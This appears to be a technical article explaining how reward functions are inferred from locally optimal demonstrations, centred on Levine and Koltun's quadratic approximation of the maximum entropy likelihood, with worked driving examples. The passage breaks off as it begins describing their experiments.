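# Recovering reward functions from locally optimal demonstrations in stochastic and multi-agent settings

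## Inferring a reward from behaviour that is only locally optimal

Inverse optimal control is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from a record of its behaviour. The reward function assigns a number to each situation and action, and represents what the agent is trying to achieve. Forward optimal control starts from a reward function and looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Machine learning researchers mostly call the inverse problem inverse reinforcement learning. They use the recovered reward to make a robot imitate an expert, to predict what a person will do somewhere new, or to find out what the person wanted. Most methods assume that the recorded behaviour was the best possible. A smaller family makes the weaker assumption that no small change would have improved it.

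### A good driver on a poor route

Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, illustrate the difference between local and global optimality with a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly but has chosen a poor route. In this example, the state $x_t$ at time step $t$ holds the car's position, heading and velocities, and the action $u_t$ is what the driver does with the pedals and the wheel. The dynamics $x_t = F(x_{t-1}, u_t)$ determine each state from the previous state and the current action. For now they are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The reward $r(x_t, u_t)$ scores one time step. The starting state $x_0$ and the actions $u = (u_1, \dots, u_T)$ fix the whole trajectory, so for a given $x_0$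 the total reward of a trip is a function of the actions alone, $R(u) = \sum_t r(x_t, u_t)$.

Searching over all functions $r$ is impractical, so the analyst usually picks some features, which are known functions of state and action, and assumes the reward is their weighted sum, $r = \sum_k \theta_k f_k$, with unknown weights $\theta_k$. For a driver, the features might be speed, distance from the centre of the lane and closeness to other cars. A demonstration is a recorded starting state and the actions that followed. The inverse problem is to find weights that make the demonstrations optimal.

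A sequence of actions $u^*$ is globally optimal if $R(u^*) \ge R(u)$ for every possible $u$. It is locally optimal if there is some distance $\varepsilon > 0$ such that $R(u^*) \ge R(u)$ for every $u$ within $\varepsilon$ of $u^*$. When $R$ is smooth and the actions have no constraints, the gradient at a local optimum is zero and $R$ does not curve upward in any direction, as measured by the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian). If the gradient is zero and $R$ curves strictly downward in every direction, the point is a local optimum. Our driver's actions are locally optimal because braking a little later or steering a little wider would make the drive worse. Taking the motorway would make it better, but that is not a small change, since shifting gradually from one route to the other would take the car off the road.

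Treating a locally optimal demonstration as globally optimal can distort the inferred reward. Suppose a driver takes a route that lasts 25 minutes, ten of them beside a river, when the motorway would take 20 minutes with no view. The driver cares only about time and has never thought of the motorway. An analyst fits a reward of $-\alpha$ per minute of travel and $+\beta$ per minute beside the river. If the analyst assumes the trip is globally optimal, then $10\beta \ge 5\alpha$, so a minute by the river must be worth at least half a minute of delay, and the analyst wrongly concludes that the driver values the river. An analyst who assumes only local optimality compares the trip with slightly different drives along the same road and doesn't infer this preference. However, this analyst would also miss the preference if the driver really had chosen the road for its view. Levine and Koltun acknowledge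 that methods that exploit global optimality learn more from each demonstration when the demonstrations are globally optimal.

Zhu and Levinson (2015), in *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, tracked cars in Minneapolis–St Paul by GPS and found that about 34% of all trips, and only 13.5% of commutes, followed the fastest path exactly. The losses were small, under five minutes in almost 90% of cases, and some may not be real losses, since people stop for coffee, drop off children, or like a particular road. Data from Rome provide stronger evidence. Mastroianni, Monechi and colleagues (2015), in *Local Optimization Strategies in Urban Vehicular Mobility*, analysed 13,527 cars over 20 working days and compared them with simulated drivers on a grid with a few fast roads. When the simulated drivers minimised time over the whole trip, the relative spread of travel times shrank as trips got longer.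 In Rome it stayed roughly constant beyond the first kilometre, and the simulation matched this once its drivers optimised only from one intermediate point to the next. The grid model is crude and gets the shape of the travel-time distribution wrong, and planning in stages is not quite local optimality in the sense just defined. Still, the Rome result is hard to reconcile with drivers who compare all routes.

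This matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models value alignment as a game in which a human and a robot share a reward function that the robot does not know at first. A machine that acts on an inferred reward also acts on any errors in the inference. If it wrongly infers that our driver loves rivers, it will keep choosing riverside roads in every new city. People rarely demonstrate global optima, and observing a thousand more commutes along the same road would not correct the mistake.

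### The maximum entropy model and its partition function

Even on the road they have chosen, people do not drive perfectly. Hands wobble, and a method that insisted on exact optimality would reject every sensible reward at the first wobble. The usual remedy comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who treat the demonstration as a random draw in which better trajectories are more probable:

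$$P(u \mid x_0) = \frac{\exp(R(u))}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int \exp(R(\tilde u))\, d\tilde u .$$

Two trajectories with equal reward are equally probable. One extra unit of reward makes a trajectory $e \approx 2.7$ times as probable, and five extra units make it about 148 times as probable, so the agent is nearly deterministic when rewards differ greatly and close to random when they differ little. Larger weights therefore describe a more consistent agent.

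The exponential form comes from maximising entropy. Many distributions over trajectories reproduce the average features of the demonstrations, and Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preference beyond what those averages require. Fitting the weights means maximising the log probability of the demonstrations. The gradient for each weight is the feature's average total in the demonstrations minus its expected total under the model, so learning stops when the modelled driver speeds and drifts out of lane as much, on average, as the real one.

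The partition function $Z$ is hard to compute. The log probability of a demonstration is $R(u) - \log Z$, where $R(u)$ involves only the demonstrated trajectory but $Z$ sums the exponentiated reward of every trajectory the driver might have taken. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing all these trajectories by working backwards. They compute the partition function at each state by summing over the available actions, each of which contributes the exponential of the reward times the partition function of the state it leads to. Dividing one action's contribution by the sum gives the probability of that action. This procedure computes a complete policy, so the analyst has to solve the forward control problem again for every trial value of the weights.

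This is feasible on a road map, such as the Pittsburgh network in Ziebart and colleagues' study, which had over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions between them. It is much harder for a car with continuous controls. The car's state takes six numbers (two for position, one for heading, two for velocity and one for turning rate), and a grid with 50 values for each has $50^6$ cells, about 16 billion. Every further dimension multiplies that by 50, so the computation grows exponentially with the state dimension. In Levine and Koltun's tests on a simulated robot arm, with two state dimensions per link, the grid version became intractable beyond two links, or four dimensions.

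$Z$ also introduces the assumption of global optimality, because its integral includes the motorway. If the driver's true reward is $-1$ per minute, the model makes a motorway trip about 148 times as probable as an equally well-driven trip by the river. An analyst who keeps seeing the river road can therefore raise the likelihood only by reducing the weight on time or rewarding the view. The model allows for mistakes but treats large ones as very improbable, so a large mistake made repeatedly looks like a preference. Integrating only over the neighbourhood of the demonstration would remove this source of error and might also take little compute. The quadratic approximation does this by replacing $R$ near the demonstration with its second-order Taylor expansion, which gives $Z$ a closed form.

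### The linear-quadratic problem with one state and one action

There is one kind of control problem in which none of this is hard. Let $x_t$ be the car's sideways distance from the centre of its lane and $u_t$ the steering correction, and suppose

$$x_t = a x_{t-1} + b u_t, \qquad r(x_t, u_t) = -(q x_t^2 + \rho u_t^2),$$

with $q \ge 0$ and $\rho > 0$. The driver dislikes being off centre and dislikes steering, and the weights $q$ and $\rho$ set the exchange rate. Linear dynamics and a quadratic cost (a cost being a negative reward) make this a linear-quadratic problem. Lall, in *Linear quadratic regulator*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, solves the general version by dynamic programming, and with plain numbers in place of matrices the argument takes a few lines.

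Write $-p_t x_t^2$ for the best total reward still available from time $t$ on, counting the penalty for $x_t$ itself. At the last step nothing follows, so $p_T = q$. One step earlier the driver is at $x_{t-1}$ and chooses $u_t$ to maximise $-\rho u_t^2 - p_t (a x_{t-1} + b u_t)^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$u_t = -k_t x_{t-1}, \qquad k_t = \frac{a b\, p_t}{\rho + b^2 p_t},$$

and putting this back into the reward gives the value of $p$ for the previous step,

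$$p_{t-1} = q + \frac{a^2 \rho\, p_t}{\rho + b^2 p_t}.$$

The second formula is the Riccati recursion, which runs backwards from the end of the trip. The feedback gain $k_t$ is how strongly the driver responds to a deviation. With $a = b = q = \rho = 1$, the values of $p$ going backwards are 1, 1.5, 1.6, 1.615 and so on, approaching 1.618, and the corresponding gains are 0.5, 0.6, 0.615 and so on, approaching 0.618. So far from the end of the trip, the driver removes about 62% of any deviation at each step.

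We can also infer the weights from the driver's behaviour. If we measure a steady gain $k$, the same equations with $a = b = 1$ give $q/\rho = k^2/(1-k)$. A gain of 0.618 means that the driver weighs deviation and steering equally, and a gain of 0.9 means that deviation counts about eight times as much. The gain fixes only the ratio, so different rewards can produce the same gain. The maximum entropy model can also recover the scale of the weights because it uses the scatter in the driver's actions. In this problem it makes $u_t$ Gaussian, with mean $-k_t x_{t-1}$ and variance $1/(2(\rho + b^2 p_t))$. Doubling both weights halves the variance without changing the gain.

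The partition function can also be computed exactly here, because the exponential of a downward-curving quadratic is a Gaussian, which has a known integral. With $n$ state dimensions, the same recursion uses matrices instead of single numbers and, as Lall notes, takes on the order of $n^3$ operations per time step. For the six-dimensional car, that is a few hundred operations per step, compared with the grid's 16 billion cells.

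Close to a given trajectory, smooth dynamics are nearly linear and a smooth reward is nearly quadratic, even though real cars and real rewards are not so in general. Many methods for inferring rewards therefore solve a linear-quadratic approximation, including methods for several agents, where the solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Forward control uses the same approximation. One guesses the actions, linearises around the resulting trajectory, solves the linear-quadratic problem, shifts the actions and repeats. According to Lall, this procedure sometimes converges, and sometimes to the global optimum. The solver can therefore settle, as our driver did, on a trajectory that is locally but not globally optimal.

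### From Kalman to locally optimal examples

Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, asked which criteria lead to a given optimal policy and solved some simple cases. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed the problem in its classic form, which is to find all the performance indices for which a given control law is optimal. He solved it for linear systems with constant coefficients, a quadratic cost and a single control variable, taking the control law as given and using no data. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, brought in data on people by taking published models of human operators tracking a target and computing the quadratic cost that each would minimise. In the simplest case the weight on tracking error was $K(K + 2a)$, where $K$ is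 the operator's gain and $a$ is the rate at which the system settles by itself. This is a continuous-time analogue of the formula for $q/\rho$ above. For some more complicated systems the weights were negative, as if the operators preferred error. Obermayer and Muckler thought their own assumptions might be responsible, since an operator who minimises absolute error, for instance, can look irrational when fitted with a quadratic cost.

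Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the problem from linear systems to general Markov decision processes, the standard model of sequential choice, and allowed the data to be observed trajectories. They found that many rewards make any given policy optimal and proposed using linear programming to choose among them, favouring rewards under which the observed policy most clearly outperforms the alternatives. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that one can perform nearly as well as the expert without recovering the expert's reward, which is enough for imitation but not for inferring the reward itself. Ziebart and colleagues then introduced the maximum entropy model and fitted it to GPS records of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Its predicted routes shared 79% of their distance with held-out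 trips, against 72% for a prediction based on expected travel times. Computing $Z$ was still slow, however. Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, noted that every earlier method they knew of repeatedly solved the forward problem in an inner loop. They avoided this by learning the value function (the best total still attainable from each state) and computing the cost function from it. Levine and Koltun objected that good features for a value function are hard to design and do not carry over from one task to another. Their 2012 method kept the features on the reward and examined the reward's shape only around the demonstrations, which removed both the inner loop and the need for the demonstrations to be globally optimal.

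## The quadratic approximation of the likelihood

Levine and Koltun keep the maximum entropy model and use the quadratic (Laplace) approximation only to compute $Z$. The analyst can then score a set of weights using derivatives along the recorded drive, without planning any drives.

### From a Taylor expansion to a closed form

Stack all the numbers in the demonstrated action sequence into one vector $u$ of length $d$. A one-minute drive recorded ten times a second, with one number for the pedals and one for the wheel, has $d = 1{,}200$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the total reward $R$ with respect to these actions and $H$ its Hessian, both taken at the demonstration. For any other action sequence $\tilde u$, the second-order Taylor expansion is

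$$R(\tilde u) \approx R(u) + (\tilde u - u)^\top g + \tfrac12 (\tilde u - u)^\top H (\tilde u - u).$$

Suppose that this quadratic curves downward in every direction, which means that $-H$ is positive definite (all its eigenvalues are positive). It then has a single peak at $\hat u = u - H^{-1} g$, the point that one step of Newton's method would reach from $u$. Completing the square around the peak gives

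$$R(\tilde u) \approx R(u) - \tfrac12 g^\top H^{-1} g - \tfrac12 (\tilde u - \hat u)^\top (-H) (\tilde u - \hat u).$$

Only the last term depends on $\tilde u$, and its exponential is a Gaussian without its normalising constant. The integral of that Gaussian is $(2\pi)^{d/2} |{-H}|^{-1/2}$, where the bars denote the determinant, so

$$Z \approx \exp\!\big(R(u) - \tfrac12 g^\top H^{-1} g\big)\,(2\pi)^{d/2}\,|{-H}|^{-1/2}.$$

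The log probability of the demonstration is $R(u) - \log Z$. The two copies of $R(u)$ cancel, leaving

$$\log P(u \mid x_0) \approx \tfrac12 g^\top H^{-1} g + \tfrac12 \log |{-H}| - \tfrac d2 \log 2\pi .$$

The first term is never positive, because $H$ is negative definite. Its size is the height of the quadratic's peak above the demonstration, which estimates how much more reward the driver could have gained by small changes. When the gradient is small, this missed reward is small and the demonstration is near a peak. The second term measures how sharp the peak is. A sharp peak concentrates the probability in a small region, so a demonstration in that region gets a high density. The two terms limit each other, because a sharper peak also means that any given wobble loses more reward. The third term is a constant. With several demonstrations, the analyst adds up their log probabilities.

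The integral still runs over every action sequence, including the one that takes the motorway. But the quadratic approximation extrapolates to such a low reward for the motorway that this sequence adds practically nothing to $Z$, so the analyst doesn't need to explain why the driver stayed off the motorway.

Most uses of the Laplace approximation expand around the peak of the distribution, not around the demonstration. For example, *Moment Matching, GANs, and all that*, a chapter of the draft textbook *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, expands around the most probable trajectory. Finding that trajectory means solving the forward problem again for each trial set of weights, whereas the demonstration is already in the data. Both versions are exact for linear dynamics and a quadratic reward. Otherwise, Levine and Koltun's version relies on the curvature staying roughly constant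 between the demonstration and the peak. The flat-topped reward $R(u) = -u^4$ shows how it can fail. The true density is highest at $u = 0$, but the curvature there is zero, so the formula gives a density of zero. Over all $u$, the formula's densities integrate to 1.5 instead of 1.

*Diversity in Action* (2020), which uses the Laplace approximation for several interacting agents, mentions two other ways to avoid the full integral: placing all the probability on the observed trajectories, and sampling trajectories by Monte Carlo methods. Sampling can reach trajectories far from the demonstration, but it generally brings back the inner loop that solves the forward problem.

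### One action and two weights

Consider a driver who passes a cyclist and moves over by $u$ metres, with reward

$$R(u) = -a(u-1)^2 - b u^2 .$$

The weight $a$ pulls the driver towards a full metre of extra clearance, and $b$ pulls towards the middle of the lane. The gradient is $g = -2a(u-1) - 2bu$ and the Hessian is $H = -2(a+b)$. Putting these into the formula gives

$$\log P(u) = -(a+b)\left(u - \frac{a}{a+b}\right)^2 + \tfrac12 \log\frac{a+b}{\pi},$$

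which is a Gaussian with mean $a/(a+b)$ and variance $1/(2(a+b))$. The reward is already quadratic, so nothing here is approximate.

Suppose the analyst has a single demonstration, at $u = 0.75$. The squared term vanishes when $a/(a+b) = 0.75$, so $a/b = 3$ and the driver cares three times as much about clearance as about staying central. The remaining term, $\tfrac12\log((a+b)/\pi)$, grows without limit as $a+b$ grows. Maximum likelihood therefore pushes both weights to infinity, which implies a driver whose choice of $u$ never varies.

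Suppose there are two demonstrations, at 0.65 and 0.85. Their mean is still 0.75, so the ratio $a/b$ is still 3. Their variance is 0.01, which determines the scale of the weights. Setting $1/(2(a+b)) = 0.01$ gives $a+b = 50$, so $a = 37.5$ and $b = 12.5$.

The same holds with many actions. Multiplying every weight by a constant $c$ multiplies the gradient, the Hessian and therefore the missed reward by $c$, while $\tfrac12\log|{-H}|$ increases by $\tfrac d2 \log c$. The likelihood is highest when the average missed reward per demonstration is $d/2$, or half a unit per action value. In the example with two demonstrations, where $d = 1$, the missed reward is $50 \times 0.1^2 = 0.5$ units for each, which matches $d/2$.

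With 1,200 action values and three weights, no choice of weights is likely to make all 1,200 components of the gradient zero, so the variation within a single long drive is usually enough to keep the weights finite, as the second demonstration did above. The weights still grow without bound if the demonstration is an exact local optimum for some choice of weights, as when a computer program has optimised it to convergence. The analyst can prevent this with a penalty on large weights, but then the penalty determines their scale. In the example with one demonstration, subtracting $\lambda(a+b)$ from the log likelihood gives $a+b = 1/(2\lambda)$, which depends only on the analyst's choice of $\lambda$ and not on the driver's behaviour.

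Other approximations of $Z$ have the same weakness. Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, replace the integral with a sum over trajectories from an optimal control solver. Once the demonstration has a lower cost than every trajectory in the sum, scaling up the weights always makes it more probable. They report that a rival method, which repeatedly scales up the exponent, drove the weights far too high. In one test it put so much weight on avoiding obstacles that a simulated point starting behind them never reached its goal. Their own method penalises large changes in the weights at each iteration, which slows their growth but, unlike scatter, doesn't determine their scale.

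### Slopes and curvatures through the dynamics

With one action, differentiating the reward is easy. In a real drive, turning the wheel now changes the car's position at every later step, and the gradient has to count all of those effects. Let $A_t$ be the derivative of the dynamics $F(x_{t-1}, u_t)$ with respect to the previous state and $B_t$ its derivative with respect to the action, both along the demonstration. A small change in $u_s$ reaches a later state $x_t$ through every step in between:

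$$\frac{\partial x_t}{\partial u_s} = A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{s+1} B_s, \qquad t \ge s .$$

(The equation for this Jacobian in the published paper has the wrong indices, as Levine and Koltun note in an erratum.)

Multiplying out these products for every pair of steps would be wasteful. Write $r_{x,t}$ and $r_{u,t}$ for the derivatives of the reward at step $t$ with respect to the state and the action. One backward pass collects everything:

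$$z_T = r_{x,T}, \qquad z_t = r_{x,t} + A_{t+1}^\top z_{t+1}, \qquad g_t = r_{u,t} + B_t^\top z_t .$$

The vector $z_t$ measures how a small change in the state at time $t$ affects present and future reward when later actions are held fixed. Backpropagation computes the same kind of gradient in neural networks.

The Hessian has three parts,

$$H = D_u + J^\top D_x J + S .$$

Here $J$ holds all the derivatives $\partial x_t / \partial u_s$. $D_u$ and $D_x$ hold the second derivatives of the reward with respect to actions and states, and are block diagonal because each step's reward depends only on that step's state and action. The last term, $S$, is the slope of the reward in each state times the second derivative of that state with respect to the actions. It comes from curvature in the dynamics and is zero when the dynamics are linear. Levine and Koltun drop it from their faster algorithms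 because the last state can depend on every pair of actions, which leaves $S$ with no pattern of zeros to exploit.

Dropping $S$ amounts to linearising the dynamics, and it can discard information about the reward. Suppose that a driver chooses a heading $u$, measured in radians from the direction of the road, and receives $\beta \cos u$ for forward progress and $-\rho u^2$ for turning the wheel. The best heading is $u = 0$, and the true curvature there is $-(\beta + 2\rho)$. Progress is linear in the car's position, so all the curvature in $\beta \cos u$ comes from how position depends on heading, and dropping $S$ leaves a curvature of only $-2\rho$. The gradient at $u = 0$ is zero for any $\beta$, so a demonstration of driving straight down the road then gives the analyst no information about $\beta$. In Levine and Koltun's own tests, however, the version that kept $S$ gave similar results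 to the versions that dropped it.

Given $g$ and $H$, the analyst can compute the likelihood directly by solving a linear system for $H^{-1}g$ and taking a determinant. Zhang and Spall (2026) note that this takes about $d^3$ operations and $d^2$ storage for a dense matrix. Their paper, *Estimating Hessian Log-Determinants without Forming the Hessian Matrix*, cites Levine and Koltun's likelihood as one use for such a determinant. The number of operations therefore grows with the cube of the drive's length. The one-minute drive needs a matrix with 1.44 million entries and about 1.7 billion operations for each trial set of weights. A modern computer can do this easily, and Levine and Koltun consider the direct method quite feasible for drives of moderate length. An hour-long drive at the same rate would take 216,000 times as many operations.

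### The likelihood in linear time

Levine and Koltun give two ways to make the computation grow only linearly with the length of the drive. The first factors $H$ into matrices whose blocks are in time order and solves for $H^{-1}g$ with one pass in each direction. The second treats the neighbourhood of the demonstration as a linear-quadratic problem and uses a version of the Riccati recursion. Park and Levine, in *Inverse Optimal Control for Humanoid Locomotion*, write out the second method and apply it to a simulated runner with 29 degrees of freedom, far too many for a grid.

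The recursion keeps track of the reward still attainable from each state near the demonstration. Let $v_t$ and $V_t$ be the gradient and Hessian of that value at time $t$, starting from $v_T = r_{x,T}$ and $V_T = r_{xx,T}$ at the end, where $r_{xx,t}$ and $r_{uu,t}$ are the second derivatives of the reward. If the reward has no terms that multiply a state by an action, each step backwards computes

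$$Q_u = r_{u,t} + B_t^\top v_t, \qquad Q_{uu} = r_{uu,t} + B_t^\top V_t B_t, \qquad Q_{ux} = B_t^\top V_t A_t,$$

and then

$$v_{t-1} = r_{x,t-1} + A_t^\top v_t - Q_{ux}^\top Q_{uu}^{-1} Q_u,$$

$$V_{t-1} = r_{xx,t-1} + A_t^\top V_t A_t - Q_{ux}^\top Q_{uu}^{-1} Q_{ux}.$$

The $Q$ terms describe how the remaining total depends on the current action, assuming that later actions adjust to it, whereas the $z_t$ of the gradient pass holds later actions fixed. The recursion also gives the feedback gain of the linear-quadratic problem, $Q_{uu}^{-1}Q_{ux}$.

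As in the lane-keeping problem with one state, each action is Gaussian under the maximum entropy model, here with covariance $(-Q_{uu})^{-1}$. *Maximum entropy optimal density control of discrete-time linear systems and Schrödinger bridges* (2022) proves the corresponding result for forward control with any number of state dimensions. The log probability of one demonstrated action, given the state before it, is

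$$\log P(u_t \mid x_{t-1}) = \tfrac12 Q_u^\top Q_{uu}^{-1} Q_u + \tfrac12 \log |{-Q_{uu}}| - \tfrac m2 \log 2\pi,$$

where $m$ is the number of action values per step. This is the earlier formula applied to a single step, and adding it up over all steps gives the likelihood of the whole drive.

A drive of two steps is short enough to check by hand. Take the lane-keeping problem with $x_t = x_{t-1} + u_t$ and $r = -(x_t^2 + u_t^2)$. The car starts one unit off centre, and the driver makes corrections of $-0.5$ and then $-0.3$. The best corrections would have been $-0.6$ and $-0.2$. Computed directly,

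$$g = \begin{pmatrix} -0.4 \\ 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad -H = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix},$$

so the missed reward is 0.03 and the determinant is 20. The recursion starts at the second step, where the car is 0.5 off centre. The best correction from there is $-0.25$, so the driver's $-0.3$ misses 0.005, and $-Q_{uu}$ is 4. At the first step, correcting by $-0.5$ when $-0.6$ was best misses 0.025, and $-Q_{uu}$ is 5. The missed rewards add up to 0.03 and the curvatures multiply to 20. Both routes give a log probability of about $-0.37$.

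With $n$ state dimensions and $m$ action values, each step takes on the order of $(n+m)^3$ operations. The one-minute drive, with six state dimensions and two action values, therefore takes about 300,000 operations, compared with 1.7 billion for the direct method. An hour-long drive would take 60 times as many, or about 18 million.

The computation can be fast without dropping $S$. Dunn and Bertsekas (1989), in *Efficient Dynamic Programming Implementations of Newton's Method for Unconstrained Optimal Control Problems*, showed how to compute the exact Newton step, which is what $H^{-1}g$ amounts to, in time that grows linearly with the number of steps. $S$ splits into one term per step, though it looks dense as a whole. Each term consists of the second derivatives of the dynamics at that step, weighted by $z_t$. The gradient pass has already computed $z_t$, so the recursion can include these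 terms as it goes. However, someone has to supply the second derivatives, which may be the harder part for a complicated simulator.

Zhang and Spall address a different difficulty, where the analyst can evaluate a function but not differentiate it. They estimate the log-determinant from function values at randomly perturbed points. In an example with 3,002 parameters, the relative error was below 1% and peak memory was 65% lower than for a basic method that estimates the full matrix. They tested the method on statistical information matrices, not on inverse optimal control, but one result suggests caution here. In a test that chose the best of six sensor layouts by comparing log-determinants, their method had less than half the error of coordinate finite differences on each log-determinant, but it picked the best layout 54% of the time, compared with 78% for finite differences. The finite-difference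 errors were larger but similar across layouts, so they cancelled in the comparison. Fitting a reward also involves comparing candidates, so errors that vary between sets of weights could lead to the wrong choice in the same way.

### Fitting the weights and the dummy feature

In the simpler of Levine and Koltun's two variants, the reward is a weighted sum of features. Each feature $k$ has a gradient $g^{(k)}$ and Hessian $H^{(k)}$ along the demonstration, so the reward's gradient and Hessian are $g = \sum_k \theta_k g^{(k)}$ and $H = \sum_k \theta_k H^{(k)}$. The features' derivatives don't depend on the weights, so the analyst computes them only once. Finite differences work if no formula is available, but features with jumps are unsuitable.

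Levine and Koltun maximise the likelihood with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that uses gradients. Writing $h = H^{-1}g$, the derivative with respect to one weight is

$$\frac{\partial \log P}{\partial \theta_k} = h^\top g^{(k)} - \tfrac12 h^\top H^{(k)} h + \tfrac12 \operatorname{tr}\!\big(H^{-1} H^{(k)}\big).$$

The expression above is a local form of Ziebart and colleagues' learning rule. The approximate model of the driver is a Gaussian with mean $u - h$ and covariance $(-H)^{-1}$. The expression equals feature $k$'s total in the demonstration minus its average under this Gaussian, with the feature expanded to second order. Learning therefore still stops when the features match, but the comparison covers only driving similar to the demonstration.

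The rule also shows when a demonstration carries no information about a feature. Suppose that one feature penalises crossing the edge of the road and is zero everywhere else. If a driver keeps well clear of the edge, the feature's gradient and Hessian are both zero, so its weight doesn't affect the likelihood. *Moment Matching, GANs, and all that* illustrates the same problem in forward prediction. Vehicle trajectories sampled from a single Gaussian approximation spread steadily sideways over time and crossed heavily penalised boundaries, because those boundaries had no effect at the trajectory used for the expansion.

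For a weighted sum of features, the approximate log likelihood is concave in the weights wherever $-H$ is positive definite. This is because the missed reward $\tfrac12 g^\top(-H)^{-1}g$, which is subtracted, is jointly convex in $g$ and $-H$, the log-determinant is concave, and both $g$ and $H$ are linear in the weights. An optimiser that stays in this region therefore cannot get stuck at a poor local maximum, even if the driver's reward has many peaks.

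Getting into the region is difficult because, for many trial weights, the reward curves upward at the demonstration in some or all directions. In the cyclist example this happens with $a = 1$ and $b = -2$, where the Gaussian integral is infinite and the logarithm is undefined. A positive determinant does not rule this out, since the curvatures in two upward-curving directions have a positive product. The recursion offers a reliable test, because $-H$ is positive definite exactly when $-Q_{uu}$ is positive definite at every step. *Cheap Newton steps for optimal control problems* describes how to run such a test on the exact Hessian, including the curvature of the dynamics, with the same amount of computation as one Newton step.

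Levine and Koltun's remedy is to add a dummy feature whose gradient is zero and whose Hessian is minus the identity matrix. Giving it a weight $\theta_r$ replaces $-H$ with $-H + \theta_r I$, which is positive definite when $\theta_r$ is large enough. They find a starting value by doubling $\theta_r$ until this matrix is positive definite for every demonstration. The dummy feature behaves like the reward $-\tfrac12\lVert\tilde u - u\rVert^2$, which favors doing exactly what the driver did. Such a reward fits every demonstration but is no use for predicting behavior on a new road, so $\theta_r$ must reach zero by the end of the fit.

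The likelihood will not remove it unaided. If every real weight is zero and $\theta_r$ is enormous, each demonstration sits on its own sharp peak with no missed reward, and the likelihood is as large as we like. A strong penalty on $\theta_r$ would hold it down, but forcing it to zero too quickly can leave $-H$ nearly singular and the computation unstable. Levine and Koltun use the augmented Lagrangian method, which solves a series of maximisation problems with the extra term

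$$-\tfrac12 \mu\, \theta_r^2 + \lambda\, \theta_r .$$

After solving each problem, they replace $\lambda$ with $\lambda - \mu\theta_r$, and they multiply $\mu$ by ten if $\theta_r$ has not decreased. The gradient of a quadratic penalty shrinks as $\theta_r$ approaches zero, so that penalty alone would need an ever larger $\mu$ to bring $\theta_r$ to zero. The linear term has a gradient that does not depend on $\theta_r$, and each round adjusts it until it balances the likelihood's gradient in $\theta_r$. For the two demonstrations at 0.65 and 0.85, they balance at $\lambda = -0.02$. The final fit then has $\theta_r = 0$ and the weights 37.5 and 12.5, the same as a fit without the dummy.

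### Rewards that are not weighted sums

A weighted sum of features works only if the analyst has thought of the right ones. A driver may like being two car-lengths behind a lorry, dislike being one length behind it and not care at ten. No weight on the distance itself can express this. The analyst could supply a bump-shaped feature for every distance, but the number of features grows quickly when there are several such quantities.

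Levine and Koltun's other variant learns the shape of the reward with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, an earlier paper by Levine, Popović and Koltun, combined such rewards with the exact maximum entropy likelihood in worlds with discrete states. The later method keeps the Gaussian process but replaces the exact likelihood with the quadratic approximation.

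The algorithm picks a set of inducing points, which are the feature values at selected moments of the demonstrations, and learns the reward $y_i$ at each one. A kernel function says how closely the rewards at two feature vectors $f^i$ and $f^j$ should agree:

$$k(f^i, f^j) = \beta \exp\!\left(-\tfrac12 \sum_k \lambda_k\big[(f^i_k - f^j_k)^2 + 1_{i\neq j}\sigma^2\big]\right).$$

Each $\lambda_k$ sets the relevance of one feature. If $\lambda_k$ is zero, the reward ignores feature $k$, and if it is large, a small change in the feature can change the reward greatly. The number $\beta$ sets the overall variance, and the small constant $\sigma^2$, which applies only to pairs of different points, keeps two inducing points from becoming exact copies. If $K$ is the matrix of kernel values between inducing points and $k_t$ is the row of kernel values between the current features and those points,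 the reward is $r(x_t, u_t) = k_t K^{-1} y$, which interpolates between the learned values. The analyst can add a weighted sum of other features to this reward.

The rest of the method needs only the first and second derivatives of this reward, which follow from the chain rule. The curvature now has two sources, since the features can curve as functions of the state and the reward can curve as a function of the features. Representing the preference of the driver who likes to sit two lengths behind the lorry requires the second source, which a weighted sum of the features lacks.

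The fit maximises the approximate likelihood of the demonstrations plus the log probability of the reward values under the Gaussian process,

$$-\tfrac12 y^\top K^{-1} y - \tfrac12 \log|K| - \tfrac12 \operatorname{tr}(K^{-2}) - \sum_k \log(\lambda_k + 1).$$

The first two terms favour simple functions. The third prevents another degenerate solution. Levine and colleagues explain that if $\beta$ or all the relevances shrink to zero, $K$ becomes singular and $-\tfrac12\log|K|$ grows to infinity, while the other terms can stay finite as long as the rewards also shrink to zero. Without the third term, the best explanation would therefore be a driver with no preferences, whatever the demonstrations showed. The last term pushes the relevances of unhelpful features towards zero.

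This flexibility has drawbacks. The objective is no longer concave, and Levine and colleagues restarted their optimiser from several random points to avoid poor local maxima. Each evaluation also inverts $K$, which takes time cubic in the number of inducing points. In the discrete version, Levine and colleagues used the states visited in the demonstrations and added random ones elsewhere, but Levine and Koltun place all the points on the demonstrated paths, where the data are most informative. Far from those points the kernel values vanish, and the Gaussian-process part of the reward returns to zero regardless of the driver's preferences there. A weighted sum of features extrapolates further, and it needs fewer demonstrations when the features are the right ones.

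## What the approximation recovers and what it misses

Levine and Koltun first tested their method on tasks where they knew the true reward. In the simplest task, an agent moves across a plane in continuous steps. The reward has a Gaussian peak in the centre with four pits around it, and subtracts the square of each action's size. The analyst has to find the weights on a grid of 25 evenly spaced Gaussian features and on the squared action size.

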